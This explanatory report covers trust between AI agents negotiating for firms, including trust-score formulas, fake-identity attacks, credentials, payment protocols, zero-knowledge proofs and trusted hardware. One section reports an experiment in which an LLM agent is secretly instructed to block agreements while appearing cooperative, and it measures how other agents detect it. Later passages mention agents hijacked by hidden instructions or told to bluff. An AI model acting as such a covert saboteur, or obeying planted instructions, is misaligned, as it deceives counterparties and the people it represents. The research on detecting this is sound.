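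Forgetting makes the retailer discard evidence that may still be valid. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the record never counts for more than ten dealings, so the score can't exceed 0.92 even after years of perfect service. The retailer then usually can't tell a supplier that fails once in 200 orders from one that never fails.

A single score can also combine unrelated kinds of reliability. A supplier that is reliable with cardboard boxes may be unreliable with circuit boards. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) notes that the reliability of language-model agents likewise varies with the task and its context. A retailer can keep separate scores for delivery, quality and the truth of what an agent says, although each score will then be based on fewer dealings.

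### Using reports from other firms

A retailer choosing a new supplier has no dealings of its own to count. FIRE, a trust model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) describe in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, combines four kinds of evidence:

- The firm's own past dealings with the counterpart.
- Reports that the firm collects from others who have dealt with the counterpart.
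- References that the counterpart collected from earlier partners and presents itself.
- Rules based on the parties' roles, such as trusting any authorized dealer to sell genuine parts.

FIRE gives recent ratings more weight and estimates how reliable each result is, based on the amount of evidence and how much the ratings disagree. References are quick to obtain because the counterpart already has them. In a simulated market of 100 providers and 500 customers, agents that used references did better after five dealings than agents relying on their own experience did after more than 100. But a counterpart will present only its best references, so they reflect its best performance more than its usual performance.

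Huynh and colleagues assumed that everyone reports honestly, which is doubtful among competing firms. If one phone maker asks another about a memory supplier, the second has a reason to call the supplier unreliable, because it may get any capacity the first turns down. A company that depends on the supplier's survival may instead exaggerate the supplier's reliability.

TRAVOS (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) scores a counterpart's reliability with the beta formula and also calculates the chance that the score is close to the true value. After 8 good dealings and 1 bad one, the chance that the score is within 0.1 of the true value is about 63%. After 80 good and 10 bad, it is about 99%. The agent asks others about the counterpart only when this chance is too low, because inaccurate reports could make a well-founded score worse.

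TRAVOS then compares each reporter's past statements with what the agent later experienced. If a reporter has often called suppliers unreliable and they turned out to be good, the agent moves its next report toward 0.5, the score for no information:

Adjusted report = 0.5 + accuracy × (report − 0.5)

If a rival retailer reports 0.2 and the estimated accuracy of such reports is 0.3, the agent treats the report as 0.41. It also counts the report as fewer dealings than the rival claims, so a rival can't dominate the score by claiming 10,000 bad deliveries.

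Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 reporters and compared it with a version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. When half the reporters lied as misleadingly as possible, both systems did better than assuming a score of 0.5 for everyone. Both did worse than that when all 20 lied, though TRAVOS was misled less. If an agent had only ten past dealings by which to judge each reporter, and half the reporters lied, its estimates could temporarily be worse than those based on its own experience alone.

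A retailer can check a rival's report on a supplier only by trading with that supplier, so it may have few chances to do so. A rival could also report accurately on unimportant suppliers and lie about the one it most wants to keep. For a critical part, a small trial order may be a better use of money than collecting more reports.

### A test with a hidden saboteur

These systems predate language models, and a language model given a computed trust score may not use it well. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* with five agents that negotiated 20 games in a row. The agents represented organizations such as a delivery company, a city transport department and a couriers' guild, which had to agree on five issues with four options each. A proposal passed if four of the five parties, including the proposer, accepted it, and each game lasted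 at most 15 rounds.

One agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement while appearing to pursue ordinary goals. It could block a deal only if an honest agent also voted no. Of the 1,024 possible deals in each game, between 7 and 10 were acceptable to all four honest agents. The honest agents included two hard bargainers in one version and one in the other. Hard bargainers were told to hold out for more than their walk-away value. Sarker and colleagues repeated each series of 20 games ten times.

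After every game, each honest agent read the public record and scored the other four from 0 to 1. Only these scores carried over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing them:

- **Beta formula.** The model counted good and bad conduct, such as keeping a commitment or adding a new demand after others had met the old one. A program then calculated the score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
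- **Rubric.** The model calculated five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- **Own criteria.** The model decided what counted as trustworthy. Most of the weight it reported went to consistency and willingness to compromise.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both reasoning before they answered. A method detected the saboteur if it gave the saboteur a lower score than every honest party, which guessing would achieve about 25% of the time. With two hard bargainers, all three methods detected the saboteur 82.5% to 100% of the time by the fifth game.

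Over all 20 games, Gemini detected the saboteur about 98% of the time with its own criteria but only 74% to 77% with the rubric. Grok did best with the rubric, at 95.5% to 97.4%, and worst with its own criteria, at 75% to 89%. The beta formula came second for both models, at about 90% to 95%, so it is the safest choice for a firm that hasn't tested which method suits its model. A saboteur running on Grok was harder to detect than one running on Gemini.

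Low scores sometimes went to honest parties. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from low-scoring parties were on the saboteur's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. A high-cost supplier that keeps refusing low offers could get a low score in the same way.

### Why knowing whom to distrust was not enough

Agents given only the scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without them. Agreement rose clearly only when the prompt also explained how to use the scores, for example by not wasting concessions on a party that would never accept, and by considering settling when trusted parties backed a bearable deal. With this advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 points, depending on the scoring method and the number of hard bargainers.

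The advice did not work on its own. When Sarker and colleagues gave it to agents whose scores were all fixed at 0.5, agreement fell by about 5 points in three of four cases. Random scores produced no significant change, but they raised Grok's agreement rate from 45.5% to 55.5% in the games with one hard bargainer, where real scores had produced the 23-point gains. Real scores therefore raised Grok's rate by 13 points more than random scores did.

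Sarker and colleagues measure the unused value of the scores with the trust-agreement gap, which is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as the increase.

To measure it, the researchers replayed the games with agents that had the advice, but gave them the scores that agents had formed without it. Any improvement would then come from using the scores better, not from forming better ones. The table shows Grok's agreement rates with one hard bargainer. Without any scores, its rate was 45.5%.

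| Scoring method | Scores without advice | Same scores, with advice | New scores formed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from using the same scores differently. With the beta formula, the advice raised the agreement rate by 30.5 points, so better use of the scores could have prevented at least 47% of the failures. The gain was this large partly because Grok's agreement rate was 10 points lower with beta scores and no advice than with no scores. With two hard bargainers, the replay raised the agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

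Gemini often formed more accurate trust scores than Grok but gained less from them. Its largest improvement was 16 points, and it did not improve significantly with two hard bargainers. The agents' private reasoning suggests why. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with two hard bargainers, one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting down a deal that suited every honest party. Gemini ignored its trust scores or set them aside in 74% to 94% of these deciding votes, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. The agents almost never noticed that their own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to reject the deal.

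A higher agreement rate is useful only if the agreements are worth having. Before the researchers introduced trust scores, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning agreed in 99.5% of games with two hard bargainers, but in 67.8% of those agreements a party accepted less than its walk-away value, compared with 45.9% for Grok without reasoning. Reasoning reduced this share to 14.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and to zero for Grok, and Gemini also made no such deals. Grok's gains were worthwhile by this standard, since trust scores and advice together raised the honest parties' surplus by 28% to 45% in its best conditions.

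A firm can apply the main lesson with little effort by giving its agent a rule for using each score, such as requiring inspection before payment when a supplier scores below 0.6. The experiment is less informative about rivals that want a deal on unfair terms, because its saboteur tried to prevent any deal. The saboteur also began obstructing in the first game, so the honest agents soon had evidence against it.

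### Fake identities and false reviews

Under the beta formula, a supplier with a score of 0.3 can raise it to 0.5 by closing its account and returning under a new name. SPORAS, a reputation system that Huynh and colleagues describe, prevents this by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score, but honest newcomers then look as bad as known cheats. Sarker and colleagues found that starting scores at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised detection by 14 points but had no clear effect on agreements. A retailer can instead offer newcomers small orders or hold their payment in escrow until the goods arrive.

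A dishonest firm can also create many identities that praise one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. This is already common in ERC-8004, a public registry that opened in January 2026 and lets agents publish identities and rate each other. Within a few months, it attracted more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains (shared public ledgers). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing those reviewers' feedback left 16% to 87% of rated agents with no valid feedback. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was at most 5.5 cents.

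The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate them anyway. The most direct remedy is to link each agent to the person or company behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this so that many endorsements from one owner no longer look independent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would require checking the legal entity behind each identity, which would make new identities more expensive. Firms in a supply network already know most partners as registered companies with addresses and factories, so they should face fewer fake identities than an open registry does.

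Firms can also make praise costly to fake by counting only reviews that follow a real payment. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rates a provider through chains of payments that lead back to providers the buyer already trusts. The method was tested on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million. Manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost a simulated attacker 20% of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarity between buyers. But the average payment was only about 9 cents, so an attacker might accept that cost to win one large supply contract.

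*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting the loss from fake identities instead of trying to detect every one. Suppose a retailer is willing to risk 2,000 on suppliers that a certain broker recommends. Each payment to one of these suppliers uses up part of the 2,000 until the supplier delivers. If a dishonest broker invents 10,000 suppliers, the retailer can still lose only 2,000. An honest broker with many good suppliers faces the same limit, so the retailer will miss some worthwhile deals.

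A firm can use fake identities to damage a rival's reputation as easily as to improve its own. Linking reviews to payments and companies helps prevent this too, but it doesn't stop a real customer from lying about a real order. To guard against such lies, a firm needs a record of each reviewer's accuracy, as in TRAVOS, or evidence such as a signed delivery receipt.

### Betrayal when the stakes are highest

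A good record can help someone commit fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious, though not because of the ratings, and the sale fell through.

The supplier in the example faces the same temptation. At δ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 1,800 to it, so it has no reason to cheat for 300. But if the retailer places an order ten times as large before a holiday, using the cheaper material would save the supplier 3,000, which is more than it would lose by ending the cooperation. The supplier's 100 good dealings don't change this calculation, because its earlier temptations were all much smaller.

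Giving large orders more weight in the trust score prevents a supplier from building a high score on trivial sales, but the score can still fall only after the supplier cheats. The retailer can reduce the temptation by splitting the order into ten deliveries and inspecting each one before paying for the next. The supplier can then gain only 300 before the retailer notices. If the goods must arrive all at once, the retailer needs a contract with a penalty or a deposit that covers the difference.

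### When an update makes the record uninformative

A human salesperson's habits change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight. The new model may leak more information, bluff more or honor its commitments more often, and the other firm's record of past dealings describes only the old model. If a software provider made the change, the company using the agent may not know about it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping, in which someone runs an altered model behind a registered identity, among the main threats to systems for identifying agents.

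A forgetting factor adapts only after several bad dealings, but if the counterpart announces a model update, the firm can discount the old evidence at once. Suppose an agent's statements have proved true 80 times and false 10 times, for a score of 0.88. If the firm counts this evidence at 30% for the new model, the record becomes 24 good and 3 bad, and the score is 0.86. The score barely changes, but the chance that it is within 0.1 of the true rate drops from about 99% to about 90%. An agent that looks only at the score would miss this added uncertainty. The firm should also lower its spending limit for that counterpart until it has new evidence.

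A counterpart may prefer to hide an update that would make others trust it less. Standard test questions could reveal some changes, and cryptographic methods can offer stronger evidence about which program is running. A sudden change in an agent's offers or errors is also a reason to check for an update, although a new manager or a new prompt could cause the same change.

### Firm, agent or model version

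These problems make it unclear whose record a trust score should describe. A late delivery is the supplier's fault whichever model negotiated the order, so it should stay on the supplier's record even if the supplier replaces the model. An invented inspection report may come from the model, the prompt or a dishonest manager, and the other firm usually can't tell which.

| Attach the score to | Advantage | Weakness |
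|---|---|---|
| The firm | The firm can't escape its record by replacing its agent | An update can change the agent's behavior without affecting the score |
| The agent | It distinguishes a careful purchasing agent from a careless one | The firm can discard the agent, or sell one with a good record |
| The model version | Many firms' experiences reveal faults sooner | The same model behaves differently under another firm's instructions |

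Each agent identity in ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can transfer, so someone could buy an agent with years of good ratings and use it for one fraud. A retailer that scores only the agent should treat it as a new counterpart when its owner changes.

The retailer should probably keep one record for each firm and label every entry with the agent and model version. It can then use all the entries to judge deliveries and payments, but give more weight to entries from the current version when judging whether the agent's statements are true. If a firm starts using a model the retailer has dealt with elsewhere, the retailer can use that experience in place of the formula's neutral starting point. For a version whose statements were true 90% of the time, it could start with nine good dealings and one bad one instead of one of each. It should keep these starting counts small, because the new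 firm may have told its agent to bluff.

The firm should stay responsible for its agents' actions in every case. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also lists owners who deny this responsibility. If the supplier could blame a false promise on last month's model and return to a score of 0.5, it would have a reason to let its agents lie and replace them whenever they were caught.

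## Checking a counterpart's claims without seeing its secrets

A good record can't show whether a counterpart's latest claim is true. Suppose an agent contacts the retailer, claims to represent the supplier and offers to sign an order for 500 units. It adds that the factory can make more than 500 units a month and has passed a safety inspection, and that the agent runs on a model version other customers have found reliable. Each claim calls for different evidence:

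| Claim | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I represent the supplier" | A credential signed by the supplier | Someone may have stolen the credential |
| "I may sign for 500 units" | A signed statement of the agent's authority | The supplier may have lowered the limit since |
| "Our factory passed inspection" | A certificate signed by the inspector | The factory may have changed since |
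| "Our capacity exceeds 500 units" | A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true | The figure may not match the real factory |
| "I run on this program" | A signed report from the processor | Somebody may have given the program false data |

The supplier could open its books instead, but the retailer would then see the supplier's costs and its other customers' orders, and could use both in the next negotiation.

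### Signed credentials and delegated authority

A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since. If an inspection company signs a certificate stating that the factory passed its audit, the supplier's agent can send it to any customer, and the retailer needs to trust only the inspection company. A certificate can become outdated, for example if the factory replaces its machines, so certificates need early expiry dates and a way for the issuer to withdraw them.

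South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, apply signatures to an agent's authority. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The retailer's agent would prove its authority to the supplier like this:

1. The purchasing manager signs in to the retailer's identity provider, the service that manages its staff accounts, and receives a token (a signed data file) that identifies the manager.
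2. The manager registers the agent, which gets its own identity token. This can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens, lists the permitted tasks and gives an expiry date.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the supplier's agent.
5. The supplier's system checks them with the retailer's identity provider, which first confirms the supplier's identity with the supplier's own provider.
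6. The supplier's agent proves its authority in the same way.

South and colleagues recommend writing the firmest limits as formal rules, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. A language model can draft the rules from ordinary instructions, but the manager should approve them.

These tokens show that a manager authorized the agent, but not that the manager had the right to do so. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's authority against the same company record that sets the authority of human staff. Before a transaction, the protocol confirms that the record is current, reserves the money against limits on single orders and total spending, and issues a single-use credential. This would detect whether a manager had lowered a limit during the talks and prevent two agents from committing the same money.

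Credentials can also prevent an agent from delegating more authority than it has, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). If the purchasing agent may spend up to 2,000, it can authorize a shipping agent to spend 200 but not 3,000.

A detailed token can reveal a firm's limits to its counterpart. If the retailer's token permits payments up to 2,000, the supplier learns the most the retailer would pay. The retailer could instead issue a token with no figure that lets its agent negotiate, then a second token for the exact contract once the agents have agreed. The supplier then risks the retailer refusing to issue the second token.

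The identity provider could also leak information, because it can see who checks the agent's tokens and could work out which suppliers the retailer is approaching. South and colleagues discuss an alternative standard, Verifiable Credentials, which lets an agent show only the facts a counterpart needs without relying on a single provider. Companies would have to do more work to withdraw and renew these credentials on a large scale.

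None of these credentials can show that an agent is behaving as its firm intended. The retailer's agent still has valid tokens even if a hidden instruction takes it over.

### What Agent2Agent and AP2 establish

Agent2Agent, the messaging standard for agents, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Each agent can publish a card that lists its skills and the sign-in it requires. A signature on the card shows that the card came from a particular web domain, but not that the agent has the skills it lists.

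An agent can also pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request can pass through several agents until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the standard doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. If the retailer's manager approves a payment of 1,800, the firms must decide themselves whether the approval still holds if the delivery date changes. Messages also have no field for the requested action, so the receiving agent has to infer from ordinary language whether "we'll take the 40" is an order.

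Sign-in between companies is also laborious. Someone usually has to register each agent separately with every partner, so a retailer with three agents and 200 suppliers would need 600 registrations. AGNTCY, which develops identity tools for agents, points to a draft standard that would replace these registrations with a web address where each agent's details and public key are available.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with authority to pay. Existing payment systems assume that a person is present at checkout, as Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, points out. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the alliance, an industry group that sets open standards (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026).

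In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed authorization, narrower than a firm's full instructions to its agent. If nobody will be present to approve the purchase, the buyer signs an open mandate with constraints, such as which goods the agent may buy. The seller then signs its offer, and the agent signs a closed mandate for that exact offer. The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the constraints. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the sale. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute.

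This suits a purchase from a catalog better than a supply contract. AP2 doesn't cover how the agents arrive at an offer, and the current version leaves out the transfer of authority from one agent to another.

| Question | Agent2Agent | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is this? | A signed card links it to a web domain | Signatures link the purchase to a user or a trusted agent provider |
| May it make this purchase? | Each company decides how to check | Yes, if the purchase meets the signed constraints |
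| Does the seller have the goods? | Not established | The seller signs the offer, but nobody else checks its stock |
| Is the price a good one? | Not established | Only as far as a constraint covers it |
| Which program wrote the offer? | Not established | Not established |

### Six grounds for trusting another agent

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another. The table applies them to the supplier's promise of 500 units.

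| Ground | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's card states the capacity | Nobody has checked it |
| Brief | An auditor signs a statement of the capacity | The statement can go out of date |
| Proof | The supplier gives a cryptographic proof about the figure | It covers only what the firms can state precisely |
| Stake | The supplier loses a deposit if it fails to deliver | Cheating may be worth more than the deposit |
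| Reputation | Earlier customers report full deliveries | The supplier may behave well until a large order |
| Constraint | The retailer's system releases payment only on delivery | Tight limits can also prevent good deals |

In this scheme, Agent2Agent relies mainly on claims and constraints, and AP2 on signed credentials, proofs and constraints. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would require proofs and deposits for actions that could do serious harm. They would use reputation to choose among eligible partners, but never to waive a check.

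The comparison is based on analysis of the designs, so it doesn't measure how much fraud each one would prevent. Still, the advice to match the evidence to the stakes is easy to apply. A signed credential may be enough for a trial order of 40 units, while an order that the retailer's whole holiday season depends on could justify an audit, a proof and a deposit.

### How a supplier can prove its capacity

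Suppose the supplier can make 620 units a month, and the retailer needs to know only that the figure exceeds 500. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the retailer of this without revealing the 620. One method has five steps:

1. The supplier sends a commitment, a coded form of 620 that hides the number but prevents the supplier from changing it later.
2. The retailer subtracts 501 from the coded number. This gives a commitment to the difference, 119, although the retailer sees neither number.
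3. The supplier writes 119 as ten binary digits, 0001110111, and sends a commitment to each digit.
4. It proves that every hidden digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
5. The retailer checks that the hidden digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the hidden difference.

If the capacity were only 480, the difference would be −21. Ten binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the supplier couldn't complete the proof.

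The subtraction works because of how the supplier forms the commitment. It combines the capacity v with a random number r, using two public values G and H from a mathematical group:

Commitment = vG + rH

Subtracting 501G from the supplier's commitment, vG + rH, leaves (v − 501)G + rH, which is a commitment to v − 501. The random number r hides v. To open the commitment to a different number, the supplier would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for present computers.

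For the fourth step, the supplier runs two short proofs in parallel for each digit, one that the digit is 0 and one that it is 1. In each proof, the supplier sends an opening message, receives a challenge and must send an answer that fits both. Anyone who knows the challenge in advance can fake the proof. The supplier may choose one of the two challenges, but together they must add up to a random number it can't control, so it can fake one proof but must complete the other honestly. The retailer can't tell which proof is fake.

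With ten digits, the retailer also learns that the capacity is at most 1,524. With 32 digits, this upper limit is too high to be informative. Repeated questions are a greater risk. If the supplier proves that its capacity exceeds 600 but declines to prove that it exceeds 650, the retailer can guess that the figure is between 601 and 650. The supplier should limit how many thresholds it will prove.

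A proof also covers only what the buyer thought to ask. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. Similarly, the supplier might prove a capacity of 620 units when it has already promised 400 to others. The retailer should ask how much capacity is still unpromised, and the supplier should have to use the same commitment with every customer and subtract each new order from it. Otherwise the supplier could promise the remaining 220 units several times.

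### A gateway for proofs between agents

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Neither Agent2Agent nor the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has a standard place in its messages for such a proof. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway that adds one to both. In the test case, a trading agent proved that a client's $7.35 million order was within a $10 million limit without revealing the order's size. An ordinary program checked the proof, so persuasive text could not affect the result.

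Gopalakrishna measured two methods on one ordinary processor core. The slower one proves a number digit by digit, as in the capacity example, and the faster one, Bulletproofs, compresses the proof.

| Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit, 32 digits | 749 ms | 766 ms | 28.3 KB |
| Bulletproofs, 32 digits | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| Bulletproofs, 64 digits | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 672 bytes |
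| Bulletproofs, 16 statements of 64 digits in one proof | 173 ms | 13.7 ms | 928 bytes |

The calculations are fast enough for use in a negotiation. Each proof is valid only for one request and one order, so an agent can't reuse it. The company's policy staff sign the rules, which prevents a hijacked agent from replacing the $10 million limit with a looser one. The gateway behaved as required in all eleven adversarial experiments, which included altered and reused proofs. But Gopalakrishna designed it mainly for agents inside one organization, so two companies would first have to agree on who signs the rules.

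The main limit is that a proof about a number doesn't show that the number matches the firm's records. A supplier that can make only 300 units can commit to the number 620 and give a valid proof that it exceeds 500. Gopalakrishna prefers to address this by producing the proof next to the database that holds the true figure and having that system sign the commitment. This works well when a company wants to guard against its own agents. Between companies, however, the supplier also controls the database and can enter 620 there. The retailer still needs outside evidence, such as an inspector's count of the machines or earlier customers' confirmation of their deliveries.

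### Showing which program is running

Another part of Gopalakrishna's design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor. Outsiders can check the program running there but cannot read or alter it. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The retailer then compares the signed fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined.

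The gateway ties the attestation to the proof so that the supplier can't combine a genuine attestation with somebody else's proof. The attestation includes a fingerprint of the commitment, and the proof includes a fingerprint of the attestation. Gopalakrishna tested this with a simulated attestation authority, not with real protected hardware. Even on such hardware, an attestation would show which program produced the number but not whether the program received true data.

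The retailer may also want to know which program wrote the messages it receives. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, point out that Agent2Agent and similar schemes assume that whoever runs an agent is honest. A supplier could swap the model or have a salesperson write the messages, and its credentials would still be valid. A TEE can rule this out for software that runs entirely inside it, but many agents rely on a model that runs outside it, on another company's servers.

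For such agents, Grigor and colleagues recommend Web Proofs, which are notarized records of an encrypted internet connection. They show that a reply came from the model provider without revealing passwords or private instructions. The overhead was typically less than three times a direct call. Even though each reply would be authentic, the supplier could still ask the model ten times and send only the reply it likes best, so the choice would be the supplier's rather than the agent's.

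Knowing which program the supplier runs is useful only if the retailer also knows how that program behaves. Attestation can support a trust score by preventing a supplier from passing off a new version as one with a good record. Any update changes the program's fingerprint, so the firms need a procedure for approving new versions. Without one, a routine fix could halt their trade.

### Letting agents inspect a secret and forget it

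Some claims are too complex to reduce to one statement. Suppose a supplier has invented a coating process that would be worth 1,000 if the supplier worked with the retailer and 400 if the supplier used it alone. The retailer won't pay without seeing the details, but once it has seen them, it can use the process without paying. The economists Arrow and Nelson described this problem around 1960. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only if the supplier can discover misuse and prove it in court.

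Stephenson and colleagues propose an "NDAI agreement", in which AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The retailer gives its agent a budget, and the supplier's agent shows the retailer's agent the process. If both agents accept a price, the TEE releases the details to the retailer and the payment to the supplier at the same time. If either refuses, the TEE deletes the session, including everything the retailer's agent saw, so nobody at the retailer ever sees the process.

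In their model, the agents divide the gain by Nash's formula. The supplier's walk-away value is 400 and the retailer's is zero. They split the additional 600 equally, so the supplier ends up with 700 and the retailer with 300. Without protection, the supplier would keep the process to itself, and they would get 400 and nothing. More generally, if the supplier can obtain a fraction α of the value alone, it receives this share of the total:

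Supplier's share = (1 + α)/2

The arrangement can still work when the agents make some mistakes. The supplier's agent refuses prices that are too low, and the budget limits how much the retailer's agent can overpay. In one example, inventions were worth up to 1 and the seller was supposed to receive 60%. The buyer still gained on average until the size of the errors reached 0.6. Without a budget cap, it stopped gaining at 0.4.

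A greater difficulty is that the retailer's agent may not be able to judge the process. It can read laboratory results, but it can't coat a sample and leave it in the rain, and it can't consult the retailer's engineers without revealing the secret. Inventions that a computer can test, such as a scheduling program, are better suited to this arrangement.

A language model also can't detect what hardware it runs on. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a follow-up study, gave the seller's agent an explanation of the TEE in its prompt. A dishonest counterpart could send the same explanation when there is no TEE. Before giving its agent the secret, the supplier should have an ordinary program check the attestation.

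### What happens if the hardware fails

TEEs are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers a secret from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to tamper with it, so the retailer should not host the machine that protects the supplier's process. Stephenson and colleagues suggest requiring evidence that the machine is in a cloud data center. They also suggest splitting the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that no single provider could reconstruct it.

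Suppose that k providers would have to collude, and that each one's breach has an independent chance p of detection. If anyone detects the plot, each provider pays a penalty C. If nobody does, they share the value of the secret equally. Colluding doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ

With a penalty of 1,000,000 and a 20% chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 250,000. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to about 2.9 million. If a secret is worth more than the limit, the supplier could reveal only part of it.

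These limits depend heavily on a detection rate that nobody knows. A side-channel attack may leave no trace. At a detection rate of 1%, the limit for three providers drops to about 92,000. The formula also assumes that breaches are independent. If all three providers use the same flawed chip, one attacker could break into every machine without any provider's help.

### Planning together on hidden numbers

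Secure multi-party computation lets firms calculate a joint result without special hardware and without showing their data to anyone. Suppose firms A, B and C have 120, 80 and 200 crates to send on shared delivery trucks and need to know the total. Each firm splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other firms.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
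|---|---|---|---|
| A's 120 crates | 70 | −30 | 80 |
| B's 80 crates | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| C's 200 crates | −60 | 90 | 170 |
| Sum | 20 | 105 | 275 |

Each firm announces only the sum of the numbers it holds. The three sums add up to 400, so the firms can book the right number of trucks without seeing each other's loads. But if B and C tell each other their loads, they can subtract both from 400 to find A's. With only two firms, each could find the other's load by subtracting its own from the total.

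Joint planning usually requires firms to multiply and compare hidden numbers as well as add them, for example to find the delivery date with the lowest combined cost. This takes many rounds of messages, which is practical for a modest scheduling problem but far too slow for a negotiation between large language models. Proving that a language model calculated an answer correctly is also slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one answer from a medium-sized model.

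| Method | Best use | What the firms must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving a precise statement, such as capacity above 500 | The source of the hidden number |
| Trusted execution environment | Running a complex program, such as a negotiating agent, on secret data | The chip maker and whoever has access to the machine |
| Multi-party computation | Calculating a simple joint plan | That too few participants will collude to expose the data |

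Multi-party computation could also replace the neutral program that sets a price from the firms' reports. Neither firm would have to trust an operator, but both could still exaggerate, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit would still apply unless the firms could prove their true figures.

An accountant might certify the supplier's cost, but the buyer's value is harder to certify because it depends on future sales. The supplier may also not want to prove its cost, since a buyer that knows the cost is 20 can offer 21. Proving capacity or certification makes a supplier more attractive without revealing how low a price it would accept, so firms will probably adopt proofs for those claims first.

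### Data spaces in the car industry

Rival companies already exchange sensitive data through simpler arrangements, such as data spaces. A data space is a set of common rules, formats and software that lets companies share data without putting it in one central database. German companies founded Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, in 2021. Its members include the rival carmakers BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, as well as suppliers such as Bosch and ZF that sell to several of them.

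Each company keeps its data on systems it controls and exchanges it through a program called a connector. Suppose a carmaker wants a supplier's capacity figures for the next six months. The supplier's connector checks the carmaker's credentials and offers the data on terms such as that the carmaker may use it only for planning. Once the carmaker's connector accepts, the two connectors record the agreement and transfer the data. Members use Catena-X to trace faulty parts, add up carbon emissions along the supply chain and compare demand with capacity.

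The common formats may help negotiating agents as much as the security does. If every member defines weekly capacity the same way, an agent is less likely to mistake a factory's maximum output for what it can spare. Suppliers also exchange data directly with each customer, so a carmaker doesn't automatically see what its rivals have ordered.

Catena-X relies more on contracts than on cryptography to protect data after the transfer. Once the carmaker can read the capacity figures, the supplier can't physically prevent the carmaker's purchasing department from using them to demand a lower price. A valid credential also doesn't guarantee that the figures are true. A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the risk of misuse by replacing the figures with a yes or no answer, but the firms would have to agree in advance on which questions matter.

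### ARIA's test of agents that trade

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a program to build tools that let agents use these methods on their own to make secure agreements without an intermediary. As ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes it, an agent would work out what its user wants to protect, negotiate security rules with the other agent, choose or design a suitable method, and report back in a way the user can verify. One proposed use is "verifiable forgetting", in which a company proves that it has deleted confidential data it received.

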